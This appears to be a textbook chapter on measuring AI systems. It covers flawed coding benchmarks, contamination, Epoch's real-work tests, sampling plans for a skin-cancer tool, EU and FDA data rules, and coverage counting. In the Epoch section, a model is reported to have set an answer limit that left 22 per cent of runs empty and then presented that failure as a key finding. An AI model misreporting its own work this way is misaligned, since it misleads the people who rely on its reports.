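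First, many tests reject correct code. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each problem. In 59.4 per cent of them, the tests or the description had serious faults. Some tests required details that the description did not specify. One imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working fix that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for features missing from the description. For example, one description mentioned only one of the three bugs that its tests checked.

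The faults affect about 82 of the 500 problems. If those problems were unsolvable, the highest possible score would be about 84 per cent. The best published score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and a reader could easily have attributed the slowdown to the models' limitations.

The other reason is contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from the software's release notes. When OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark, all three reproduced original fixes or details of the problem text. Scores are therefore distorted in both directions, because faulty tests lower them and memorisation raises them.

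The audit looked only at problems that o3 tended to fail, so it was better suited to finding tests that reject correct code than tests that accept bad code. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, some because incomplete fixes can pass, and withdraws the recommendation. The best pass rate had by then reached 80.3 per cent, so if the estimate is right, at least 10 percentage points of that score must come from broken tasks.

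Even a perfect test of behaviour would leave out much of what programmers mean by good work. The company Cognition built FrontierCode to measure instead whether a project's maintainers would merge a change (accept it into their code). Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A change scores zero if it fails any "blocking" criterion, and otherwise earns points for the criteria it meets.

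One task asks for a single function that issues all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The user sees the same text either way, so an ordinary test would pass the change. But if someone later sends warnings to a file, only the first line will go there, and the maintainer's criteria reject it.

Cognition also tried to avoid the `get_annotation` fault by having a language model adapt the tests to the names each solution uses. To check the tests, task authors write a bad solution designed to pass them and a good but unusual one that should pass.

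Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version of the FrontierCode benchmark, with larger tasks, more projects and 43 per cent more blocking criteria. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. At launch the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5 per cent.

This proxy is closer to its construct than unit tests are, but no maintainer decides whether to merge a model's change. A language model grades some of the criteria, and those grades have the weaknesses of any language-model judge. The standard may also be higher than the one maintainers apply in practice. In 80 per cent of the tasks, the benchmark's reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, often because reviewers had found a flaw in the accepted change. A direct check would be to send models' changes to maintainers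 who have not seen the criteria and count how many they merge.

### Finished work and dependable answers

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. These tests are meant to measure whether a model can do a task well enough for staff to hand it over. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the output by the standards the group applies to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round, meeting 65 per cent of the rubric items on average.

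A score of 65 per cent does not mean that 65 per cent of the work is done, because the missing items may be the hard ones. Epoch would have rejected or revised each of these outputs if an employee had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

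*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard in November. Two of the six, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, led the index. A model can therefore top the index and still produce work that Epoch would not accept from an employee.

These tasks come from one small organisation, Epoch, which grades them by its own standards. Models fail all of them partly because Epoch leaves out tasks that models can already do. In the October round, Hong and colleagues dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

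Accuracy on a single try is the usual proxy for whether users can depend on a model's answers, but two models that both score 97 per cent can be very different to work with. If one always fails the same 3 per cent of questions, it still scores 97 per cent when it must answer each question correctly five times in a row, and its users can learn what to avoid. If the other has a 3 per cent chance of failing any question on each try, its score falls to $0.97^5$, or about 86 per cent, and its users cannot predict when it will fail. Asking each question once does not distinguish the two models, so a team that needs dependable answers should ask each question several times.

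### When a flawed benchmark still ranks models correctly

Someone who only wants to choose between models may not care whether the scores mean what they claim, as long as the better model comes out ahead. Write $\theta_m$ for the ability of model $m$, and its score as

$$s_m = a + b\,\theta_m + u_m,$$

where $a$ and $b$ (a positive number) are the same for every model and $u_m$ is an error particular to this one. This is a simple latent factor model, the kind that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) proposes for checking whether several benchmarks measure the same ability. If model A is better than model B, the benchmark ranks them correctly when

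$$b(\theta_A - \theta_B) > u_B - u_A.$$

A fault that affects all models equally changes $a$ or $b$ but not the ranking. If every model failed the 82 faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified, all would lose 16 points and their order would stay the same. But if B had memorised the fixes for 31 of them and A had not, B would gain 6.2 points and rank above A even if A could solve 25 more of the sound problems.

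Companies can add such errors themselves. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the company's Llama 4 team "used different models for different benchmarks". If so, the published scores did not all come from one model.

A gap between two models' scores also has to exceed the noise before it is good evidence of a difference in ability. On 500 problems, a score near 80 per cent has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so two models need to be about 5 points apart before chance becomes an unlikely explanation (somewhat less if they tend to fail the same problems). Few of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed give enough information for a reader to check this.

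FrontierCode's two latest versions show how well an order can hold when the scores themselves change.

| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost | Score on version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 9.1 | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 10.5 | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 26.1 | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 19.0 | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 21.2 | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 22.7 | 24.3% |
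| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 26.5 | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 24.6 | 19.3% |

Of the 28 pairs of models, 24 rank in the same order on both versions, including every pair more than three points apart on the older one. Three of the four reversals involve SWE-2. Someone choosing between the top two models and the bottom two could have used either version, but neither gives a reliable estimate of how often a model's work is good enough to merge. The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same company made both versions by largely the same method.

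A ranking applies only to the ability that the benchmark measures. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index, while Fable led by 167 to 164 on the software benchmarks alone. A software company that followed the overall order would have picked the model that scored lower on software. The order is also of little use for deciding whether to let a model work unsupervised, since even the best of Epoch's six models did not meet the standard for an employee.

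## Planning data collection for an intended population

The coeliac model had sound labels and good accuracy, but all its data came from patients whom doctors had already chosen to test. A written data plan can expose such a problem before anyone collects data. The team states who the system is for and where people will use it, lists the attributes that might affect the results, and names a source of cases. It then chooses a sampling method, sets the number of cases for each group, and decides how to label them. After collecting the data, the team records what it did, which may differ from the plan.

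### Who is in the data and who uses the system

Suppose a regional health service wants a tool to help family doctors decide which skin spots a specialist should see. The doctor photographs the spot, and a model estimates the probability of cancer. The intended population is every adult in the region who shows a family doctor a worrying spot. The conditions of use are an ordinary phone, a dim consulting room and a doctor with no training in photography.

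A system can fail even with data on the right people if the data leave out the conditions in which it will be used. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease was highly accurate on existing images, but clinics ran into problems with image conditions and patient throughput, which nobody had tested.

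An attribute belongs on the team's list if it could change how a spot looks, how likely the spot is to be cancer, or how reliable the label is. Skin tone, age, part of the body, phone model and clinic all qualify.

The sampling frame is the list from which the team draws its cases. Family doctors' appointment records would make a good frame, though they omit people who have no doctor. A specialist hospital's photo archive would be easier to obtain, but it has the same problem as the coeliac example because it contains only patients a doctor has already referred.

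Convenient sampling frames can be very unrepresentative. *Towards Enhancing Data Equity in Public Health Data Science* (Wang, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) reports that 87 per cent of participants in studies linking genes to traits and diseases had European ancestry, compared with 9 per cent of the world's population. South Asia has 24.2 per cent of the world's people but accounted for 1.8 per cent of the research on electronic health records in 2024.

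The sample consists of the patients whose photographs the team obtains, after some have refused or missed their appointments. The people who use the system may be different again. A year after launch, pharmacies might adopt the tool, or patients might send in photographs from home. Random selection helps only with the step from frame to sample. It cannot add people missing from the frame, get reluctant patients to take part, or account for changes in use after launch, so the health service would also have to keep track of who uses the tool.

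### What "representative sample" can mean

In 1895 the statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer proposed to the International Statistical Institute that a carefully chosen part of a population could stand in for the whole. He wanted the sample to be an "approximate miniature" with the same proportions as the population. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) points out that no sample can match its population on every variable and combination of variables. A team can therefore claim a match only on named attributes. The team must also know how common those attributes are in the population, as the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes.

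Besides this match in proportions, "representative" has at least three other senses. In survey statistics, it can mean that the team knows each person's probability of selection. Jerzy Neyman argued in 1934 that the word should describe the method rather than the sample. In his view, a team may deliberately select some groups more often than others, because it can later correct for this using the known probabilities.

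In machine learning, "representative" often refers to coverage, meaning that the data include enough of every relevant group. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, compare this to Noah's Ark, which carried two of every animal, no matter how common each was.

A sample can also be representative in the sense that it suits a particular question. Epidemiologists disagree about how much freedom this gives researchers in choosing a sample. *Predictive Representativity* (Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues, 2025) describes an argument by Rothman and others that research on causes should not aim for representative samples, because controlling for other influences matters more. Critics reply that selective participation can distort the associations researchers want to study, and cite UK Biobank's participation rate of 5.5 per cent. Rothman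 accepts that descriptive questions may need representative samples. The tool's accuracy among the region's patients is a descriptive question, so his argument would not excuse the health service from sampling carefully.

These senses can conflict. A random sample of 100 patients has known selection probabilities but has a 13 per cent chance of containing nobody from a group that makes up 2 per cent of the population. A volunteer panel with many people from every group has good coverage, but nobody knows how likely each person was to join.

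Morales-Forero and colleagues tested five image classifiers trained on HAM10000, a widely used collection of skin photographs from Austria and Australia. The collection has about 20 photographs of light skin for every one of dark skin, which may be close to the proportions in the source population. On 167 photographs from Bogotá, all five classifiers were worse at detecting malignant spots on darker skin. A collection with roughly the right proportions may therefore still have too few examples of some groups of patients.

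The test set was small and not a random sample, and skin tone may not be the only cause. Spots on darker-skinned people often appear on the palms and soles, so the models may have had trouble with those parts of the body. HAM10000 does not record skin tone, so researchers cannot check this within the collection.

### How many people each group needs

The number depends on how precisely the team wants to know the result. If it expects an accuracy of $p$ and wants to estimate it to within $d$ at 95 per cent confidence, the usual formula is

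$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}.$$

Estimating an accuracy of 90 per cent to within 5 percentage points requires $3.84 \times 0.09 / 0.0025$, or about 139 people. The size of the population hardly matters unless it is small. The same precision for a group that makes up 2 per cent of the population requires 139 people from that group, so a simple random sample would have to include about $139/0.02 = 6{,}950$ people.

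Even that number yields 139 only on average. To be 95 per cent sure of getting at least 139, the team would need a sample of about 8,000.

Other goals require more people. If the tool might be right only half the time for some group, the formula gives 385. Comparing two groups of 139 leaves a margin of about 7 points on the difference between them, so the study could easily miss a true gap of 5 points. If the health service wants to know what share of cancers the tool detects, only patients with cancer count towards the sample. When one spot in ten is cancerous, finding 139 cancers requires about 1,390 members of the group, or a random sample of about 69,500 patients.

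The formula also assumes that cases are independent, which twenty photographs of one patient's back are not. Reinke and colleagues, who compiled common validation errors with a panel of 92 experts, found in experiments on surgical video that ignoring this dependence can understate uncertainty and even change which algorithm ranks first. A standard correction multiplies the required number of images by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of images per patient and $\rho$ is the correlation between results for the same patient. With 20 images per patient and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 10.5. The team would then need about 1,460 images from 73 patients to match 139 patients with one image each.

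### Oversampling and the weights that undo it

A team can avoid most of this cost by selecting members of the small group more often than others. Suppose the health service draws 139 patients at random from the 2 per cent group and 1,251 from everyone else. The group now makes up 10 per cent of a sample of 1,390. To describe the region's patients as a whole, the team gives each person a weight equal to the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample:

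$$w_{\text{group}} = \frac{0.02}{0.10} = 0.2, \qquad w_{\text{others}} = \frac{0.98}{0.90} \approx 1.09.$$

If the tool is right for 60 per cent of the group and 92 per cent of everyone else, its raw accuracy in the sample is 88.8 per cent and its weighted accuracy is 91.4 per cent. The weighted figure is the correct estimate for the region, but the team should also publish the 60 per cent figure because the weighted average almost completely hides it.

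Weighting reduces precision, so for the overall figure these 1,390 people give an estimate about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,298 would. A team may also prefer to leave the weights out of training. With them, a mistake on a member of the group would count less than a fifth as much as a mistake on anyone else, which would defeat the purpose of collecting more examples from the group.

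The table compares three ways of finding 1,390 patients.

| Sample | Known selection probabilities | People from the 2% group | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw from all patients | Yes | About 28 | Overall accuracy |
| Random draws from each group | Yes | 139 | Accuracy in each group, and overall with weights |
| Volunteers, until each group is full | No | 139 | Large faults, but no reliable estimate for the region |

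Drawing from each group separately is called stratified sampling, and it requires a sampling frame that records each person's group. If appointment records don't include skin tone, the team has to ask about 6,950 patients to find the 139 it needs. This may still be cheaper than labelling a random sample. Suppose labelling a patient, which takes a photograph and a reliable diagnosis, costs £50, and a screening question costs £2. Labelling a random sample of 6,950 would cost £347,500, while screening 6,950 people and labelling 1,390 of them would cost £83,400.

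Weights correct for the team's own choices, but they correct for patients' refusals only if the team can measure what caused them. If people with the most worrying spots stay away because they fear the result, giving the remaining patients larger weights will not add those spots to the data.

### Validation samples

The best label for a skin spot comes from examining the tissue in a laboratory, but doctors cannot take tissue from thousands of people whose spots look harmless. Many projects face a milder version of this problem, in which a good measurement exists but is too expensive to use on everyone. These projects can use a proxy for all cases and the good measurement for a random subset, called a validation sample.

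Dell and Rambachan explain how to combine the two. Write $\hat{m}_i$ for the proxy's value for case $i$ and $m_i$ for the careful measurement. With $N$ cases in total and $n$ in the validation sample $V$, the corrected average is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{m}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in V}(m_i - \hat{m}_i).$$

The second term is the average error of the proxy, estimated where both values are available.

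Suppose a city's complaint model flags 30 per cent of its 10,000 blocks as dangerous, and inspectors examine 200 blocks chosen at random. They find 18 dangerous blocks that the model missed and 8 flagged blocks that are safe. In this sample, the model undercounts dangerous blocks by $(18-8)/200$, or 5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the city is 35 per cent, give or take 4.9 points. If the model flagged 62 of the 200 blocks, then $62-8+18=72$ were dangerous, and the inspections alone would give an estimate of 36 per cent, give or take 6.7 points. The model's flags are a flawed proxy for danger, but using them narrows the margin of error. A very poor proxy would narrow it very little, and the team could use the inspections alone.

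Dell and Rambachan report that a couple of hundred careful labels are often enough for a yes-or-no question when the proxy is reasonably accurate. A team can also send inspectors more often to blocks where the model is likely to be wrong, provided it records each block's probability of selection and weights the differences accordingly. Every block must have some chance of a visit, because if inspectors went only to blocks with complaints, the team could not use weighting to find out what the model misses elsewhere.

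The method corrects the average but not the individual predictions. The city would know that about 3,500 blocks are dangerous, but its list of the worst twenty would be no more accurate. The average error can also differ between districts, and a district with 2 per cent of the blocks would have only about four inspections, far too few to estimate a separate correction.

The method also cannot correct errors in the careful measurement itself. If the inspectors' checklist omits kerbs that a wheelchair user cannot get over, the corrected figure leaves them out too. If tired inspectors overlook hazards, the correction is calculated as if those hazards did not exist. If inspectors skip streets where they feel unsafe, the sample is no longer random, and the correction describes only the streets they visited.

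### Documenting the data

Other people will reuse the data without reading the plan. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard quote a claim from the documentation of a dataset sampled from Wikipedia: "it's representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information". The claim includes no population or method, so nobody can check it. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard propose adding questions about representativeness to existing templates for dataset documentation.

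For the skin tool, a useful record would name the clinics and dates, and say how many patients the team approached and how many refused. It would include the method of diagnosis and the selection probabilities, which later users would need to calculate weights. It would also list what the team did not collect. For example, the health service would need to know that the data include no photographs from patients' homes before it extends the tool to home use.

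### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act legally requires much of this planning for systems it classes as high-risk. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires suitable practices for design choices, data collection, labelling, and the detection and correction of bias. Developers must also state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", which comes close to requiring a measurement model. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, to the best extent possible, complete and free of errors. They must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use, as far as the system's purpose requires. For high-risk systems built without training a model on data, these requirements apply only to the test data.

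The article sets no minimum number and does not define "representative". Its reference to appropriate statistical properties for the groups concerned suggests that matching overall proportions may not be enough. A developer could argue for any of the senses above, so the safest course is to state which sense the plan follows and why that sense suits the system's purpose.

These duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

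### American guidance for medical devices

American guidance is more specific but not binding. In draft guidance published in January 2025, the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, asks manufacturers to show how their data represent the intended patients. It asks them to describe the range of disease, patients' demographics, the equipment and the clinical sites, and to report results by subgroup. It also recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the development data, and that annotators work without seeing each other's decisions. Manufacturers are also asked to describe the uncertainty in the reference standard, which is the best available measure of a patient's true condition.

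The draft also warns that rulers in photographs of melanoma could mislead a model in the same way as doctors' ink marks. Test photographs from the same source would have the same flaw, which is one reason to collect test photographs from other sites.

For example, the draft says that at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate for clinical validation. Three sites are much better than one, but they are still a weak check on differences between sites. If a device fails at one hospital in five, a random sample of three hospitals will include none of the hospitals where it fails about half the time ($0.8^3 = 0.51$).

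Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising the guidance is among the FDA's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. In aviation, regulators and engineers tie data requirements more closely to a written operational design domain.

### Whether to collect sensitive attributes

A team can check the skin tool's accuracy by skin tone or ethnicity only if it records them, but data protection law restricts the collection of such data because others could use it to discriminate. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) examines the AI Act's original provision for addressing this conflict, Article 10(5), which the 2026 amendments replaced with a new Article 4a.

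*Art. 4a AI Act*, as published on ai-act-law.eu, allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data in exceptional cases, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The new article extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems, but does not oblige these additional groups to look for bias.

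EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, objects that the amendments weaken or complicate the safeguards on sensitive data. More organisations may now handle such data, and someone could steal or misuse each additional copy. Mondaq's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on simplifying AI rule implementation* reports that the EU's data protection authorities recommended in January 2026 keeping the requirement that the processing be strictly necessary. The final text includes that condition.

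The safeguards also make some checks harder. A team that deletes ethnicity records after correcting a model may have to collect them again when it updates the model. The ban on access by other parties could prevent an outside auditor from repeating the analysis.

Some patients may refuse to give their ethnicity because they do not trust a health service with it, and others because they do not recognise themselves in the categories on the form. Another reason is that in a small town, age, ethnicity and diagnosis together can identify a person even without a name. If refusals are more common in one group, asking the question can make the sample less complete.

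A compromise is to collect sensitive attributes only for the test sample, from patients who agree, and to store them separately from the photographs. The health service would then hold these data on 1,390 people rather than on every patient, though if it had to screen for skin tone, it would first have to ask thousands more. The sample would be enough to measure a gap in accuracy between two groups, but it would not provide the extra training examples the team might need to close the gap.

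## Checking coverage by counting combinations of attributes

Once the health service has its photographs, it can count how many show each combination of attributes, such as skin colour and body part. Counting one attribute at a time can miss gaps, because a collection may have many photographs of dark skin and many of palms and soles, but none of palms or soles with dark skin. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) offers a method for finding such gaps across many attributes and for choosing the fewest new records that would fill them.

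### Patterns and gaps in twenty photographs

Suppose the service has twenty photographs and records three yes-or-no facts about each: whether the patient has dark skin, is over 60, and has the spot on a palm or sole. If 1 means yes and 0 means no, 110 describes a dark-skinned patient over 60 whose spot is not on a palm or sole.

| Combination | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
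| Photographs | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A pattern is a combination that can leave some entries unspecified, marked X. For example, the pattern 1X1 matches dark-skinned patients of any age with a spot on a palm or sole. A pattern's coverage count is the number of records that match it, so 1XX has a count of 3 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 4. A pattern is uncovered if its count is below a threshold that the team sets, here 3. Asudeh and colleagues suggest a threshold of about 30 for real data, a rule of thumb from survey statistics.

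Each of the three entries can be 0, 1 or X, which gives 27 patterns. The six patterns with one specified entry have counts of 16, 4, 11, 9, 14 and 6, so each attribute appears adequately covered on its own. Of the twelve patterns with two specified entries, 11X has one photograph and 1X1 has none. Of the eight complete combinations, 101, 110 and 111 have too few photographs.

That makes five uncovered patterns, but three follow from the other two. If the collection has only one photograph of a dark-skinned patient over 60, it cannot have three of such patients with spots on their palms or soles. Replacing a specified entry with X gives a parent of the pattern, and filling in an X gives a child. A maximal uncovered pattern is an uncovered pattern whose parents are all covered. The parents of 11X are 1XX and X1X, with counts of 4 and 9, so 11X is maximal, and so is 1X1. The team therefore needs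 to read only two lines: too few dark-skinned patients over 60, and no dark-skinned patients with spots on their palms or soles.

### Searching without counting every pattern

With ten attributes of four values each, there are $5^{10}$ patterns, almost ten million, because a pattern can also leave an attribute unspecified. A search can skip many of them because specifying another attribute never increases the number of records a pattern matches.

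One of the paper's algorithms starts at the top, with XXX, fills in entries one at a time, and does not search below an uncovered pattern. This avoids only three counts in the example, but if the collection had no dark-skinned patients, 1XX would be uncovered and the search would skip the eight patterns below it. Another algorithm starts at the bottom and adds the counts of children to get their parent's count (1XX is 10X plus 11X, or 3 + 1). It stops wherever a pattern is covered, since that pattern's parents must be covered too, so it is quick when the data have few gaps.

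DeepDiver, the fastest algorithm overall, follows one path down to an uncovered pattern and then climbs through uncovered parents until it reaches a maximal one. It can then rule out everything above that pattern, because it is covered, and everything below, because it cannot be maximal. On a million Airbnb listings with up to 17 attributes, all three algorithms finished within two minutes.

No algorithm can be fast on every dataset, because the list of gaps can itself be enormous. Take $n$ records and $n$ yes-or-no attributes, with $n$ even, where each record has a single "yes", in a different place from all the others. Set the threshold at $n/2 + 1$. A pattern that specifies "no" for $n/2$ attributes excludes $n/2$ records and matches the other $n/2$, one too few. Changing any one of those entries to X brings in one more record, which is enough. Every choice of $n/2$ attributes therefore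 gives a maximal uncovered pattern, and the number of choices is

$$\binom{n}{n/2} \approx \frac{2^n}{\sqrt{\pi n/2}}.$$

This is 184,756 for 20 attributes and about 138 billion for 40.

Real data produce a shorter list, but it can still be too long to act on. With a threshold of 50, a sample of 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 attributes had several thousand maximal uncovered patterns. Only one had a single specified entry, and fewer than forty had two. Asudeh and colleagues call the number of specified entries in a pattern its level, and suggest concentrating on low levels, where a gap affects more people.

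### Choosing the fewest new records

Suppose the health service wants every pattern up to level two covered. It needs two more photographs for 11X and three more for 1X1. Collecting them separately would take five photographs, but three of type 111 would fill both gaps. The level-three patterns 101 and 110 would still be short.

Finding the best choice in general is a hitting-set problem, which means picking the fewest items such that each of several given sets contains at least one of them. Here the items are complete combinations, and each uncovered pattern is the set of combinations that match it. For example, the pattern 11X is the set {110, 111} and 1X1 is {101, 111}, so 111 hits both. No known method always finds the smallest answer quickly. A greedy method repeatedly picks the combination that matches the most remaining uncovered patterns until none are left. Its answer can be larger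 than the best one, but by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of patterns.

The method must target every uncovered pattern at the chosen level, not only the maximal ones. If the collection had no photographs of dark-skinned patients, adding three of type 111 would cover 1XX but leave 10X empty.

A person with knowledge of the subject also has to rule out impossible combinations, such as pregnant men, and decide which gaps matter. They should consider cost before following the output, because the smallest set of records may not be the cheapest to collect. Suppose one patient in 2,000 is of type 111, one in 200 is of type 101 and one in 100 is of type 110. The service would have to screen about 6,000 people to find three of type 111, but only about 600 to find enough of the other two types to fill the same gaps.

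### The COMPAS test

Asudeh and colleagues tried the method on data published by ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation. The data covered 6,889 people assessed with COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. The attributes were sex, four age bands, four racial categories and seven kinds of marital status. They form 224 complete combinations, so an even spread would put about 31 people in each.

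With a threshold of 10, every individual value was covered, but there were 65 maximal uncovered patterns. Nineteen of these were pairs of values (level two), almost a fifth of the 102 possible pairs. For example, there were only two records of widowed Hispanic people, both of whom had offended several times. After unknown marital status and people under 20 who were not single were excluded, the greedy method proposed five profiles to collect, such as widowed Hispanic people between 20 and 40.

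To see whether gaps in coverage affect accuracy, they trained a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of simple questions, on the same four attributes. They set aside 20 of the 100 Hispanic women as a test group and varied how many of the other 80 were in the training data. With none, the model was right for fewer than half of the test group, while its overall accuracy stayed at 76 per cent. Adding Hispanic women raised accuracy for the test group and left the overall figure unchanged. Hispanic women make up only 1.5 per cent of the dataset, so even a 30-point improvement for them would raise the overall figure by less than half a point.

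With 20 people in the test group, each person counts for 5 percentage points. "Fewer than half" correct means at most nine, which gives a 95 per cent interval from about 23 to 68 per cent. The shortfall against 76 per cent is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. Asudeh and colleagues saw the improvement slow at around 40 records and took this as support for a threshold near 30, but a test group of 20 is too small to establish how many records are enough. They also derived the label from each person's number of prior offences, so the experiment measures accuracy on that label, not the prediction of future crime.

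### Counting pairs

Software testers have long used a related measure. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines the *t*-way combinatorial coverage of a dataset as the share of all valid combinations of $t$ attribute values that appear in the data at least once. Three yes-or-no attributes form three pairs, and each pair has four value combinations, which makes 12 in all. The twenty photographs contain 11 of the 12, so their pairwise ($t = 2$) coverage is 92 per cent. Only 1X1 is missing. The combination 11X counts as covered because one photograph is enough.

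Pairwise coverage takes very few records. The four combinations 000, 011, 101 and 110 together contain all 12 pairs. Testers rely on pairwise coverage because they assume that most failures involve only a few factors at once, as *TestifAI* (2026) explains. If the skin tool fails only on dark-skinned patients over 60 with a spot on the palm, those four photographs will not reveal the failure.

The result also depends on how the tester defines the attributes, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) points out for tests that change both an image and a question about it. Suppose there are three kinds of image damage and three kinds of rewording, each at three strengths. If the nine damaged versions are the values of one attribute and the nine rewordings the values of another, full pairwise coverage takes 81 tests. If kind and strength are separate attributes, it takes only nine. Both test suites score 100 per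 cent, so *M$^3$-Test* judges a suite by the failures it exposes rather than by coverage alone.

For systems already in use, a variant of the measure gives the share of combinations occurring in operation that never occurred in training. If pharmacies started using the skin tool and their photographs contained all 12 pairs, the share would be one in twelve, and the health service would know to collect photographs with the pair missing from training.

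The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance is that developers should show that test data cover the whole operational design domain (ODD). In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) counted the input combinations for VerticalCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. Dividing its five inputs into ranges gave 55,296,000 combinations. They reduced these to 192,000 by assuming that the other aircraft flies level and by leaving out the system's previous advice.

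Physical limits ruled out more combinations. An aircraft that can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet a minute moves at most about 530 feet vertically in ten seconds, so it cannot hit one that is 1,000 feet above it and ten seconds away. Stefani and colleagues also dropped encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart, which left 76,416 combinations. Their 1.97 million rows of data, from simulations run for other purposes, covered 2,001 of these, or 2.62 per cent. The method lists the missing combinations so that engineers can simulate them next. But the list has no encounters in which the other aircraft climbs, or in which an aircraft that is moving away turns back.

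### Geometric measures for continuous quantities

To count combinations, a team must divide continuous quantities such as age or brightness into ranges, and the counts don't reveal gaps within a range. Geometric measures don't need these ranges but have other faults, which Stefani and colleagues summarise from work by Hirschle and others.

Suppose room brightness runs from 0 to 10 and the health service has photographs taken at 0, 1, 9 and 10. The convex hull is the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the samples. Here it runs from 0 to 10, so coverage measured by the hull is 100 per cent, even though no photographs were taken between 1 and 9. Hulls also become very hard to compute with many quantities.

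Another measure draws a sphere around each sample and adds up the space that the spheres fill. On a line, the spheres are intervals. With a radius of 1, the total is 6 units, or 60 per cent of the range. With a radius of 2, the total is 100 per cent, even though the stretch from 3 to 7 is still empty. With a radius of 3, it is 140 per cent, because the intervals extend past both ends of the range.

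Kernel density estimation places a smooth bump over each sample and adds the bumps together, so sparse regions show up as low points. Hirschle and colleagues found that it worked better with many quantities and could locate the gaps. But someone still has to choose the width of the bumps. Very wide bumps would hide the gap in the middle, and very narrow ones would make every space between two photographs look like a gap.

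### What a full count can miss

A count can only use attributes that somebody chose and recorded. HAM10000, for instance, does not record skin tone, so counting its attributes could not have revealed its shortage of images of dark skin.

Reaching the threshold does not guarantee good performance either. In further COMPAS tests, Asudeh and colleagues removed either the women or the men in the "other races" category from the training data. With no training records for the group, accuracy was 39 per cent for the women and 59 per cent for the men. Asudeh and colleagues attribute the difference to the men being more similar to the people who remained. A group that resembles the rest of the data may need few records of its own, while an unusual one may need far more than 30. The threshold also does not require the records to be varied, so 30 photographs of the same patient would meet it.

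Coverage also doesn't measure whether the labels are right. The city's street-map table has a row for every block but still has label bias. Stefani and colleagues describe coverage as necessary for safety but not sufficient, because a data point in a range shows only that someone tested that range, not that the system behaved correctly there.

### Finding groups in images

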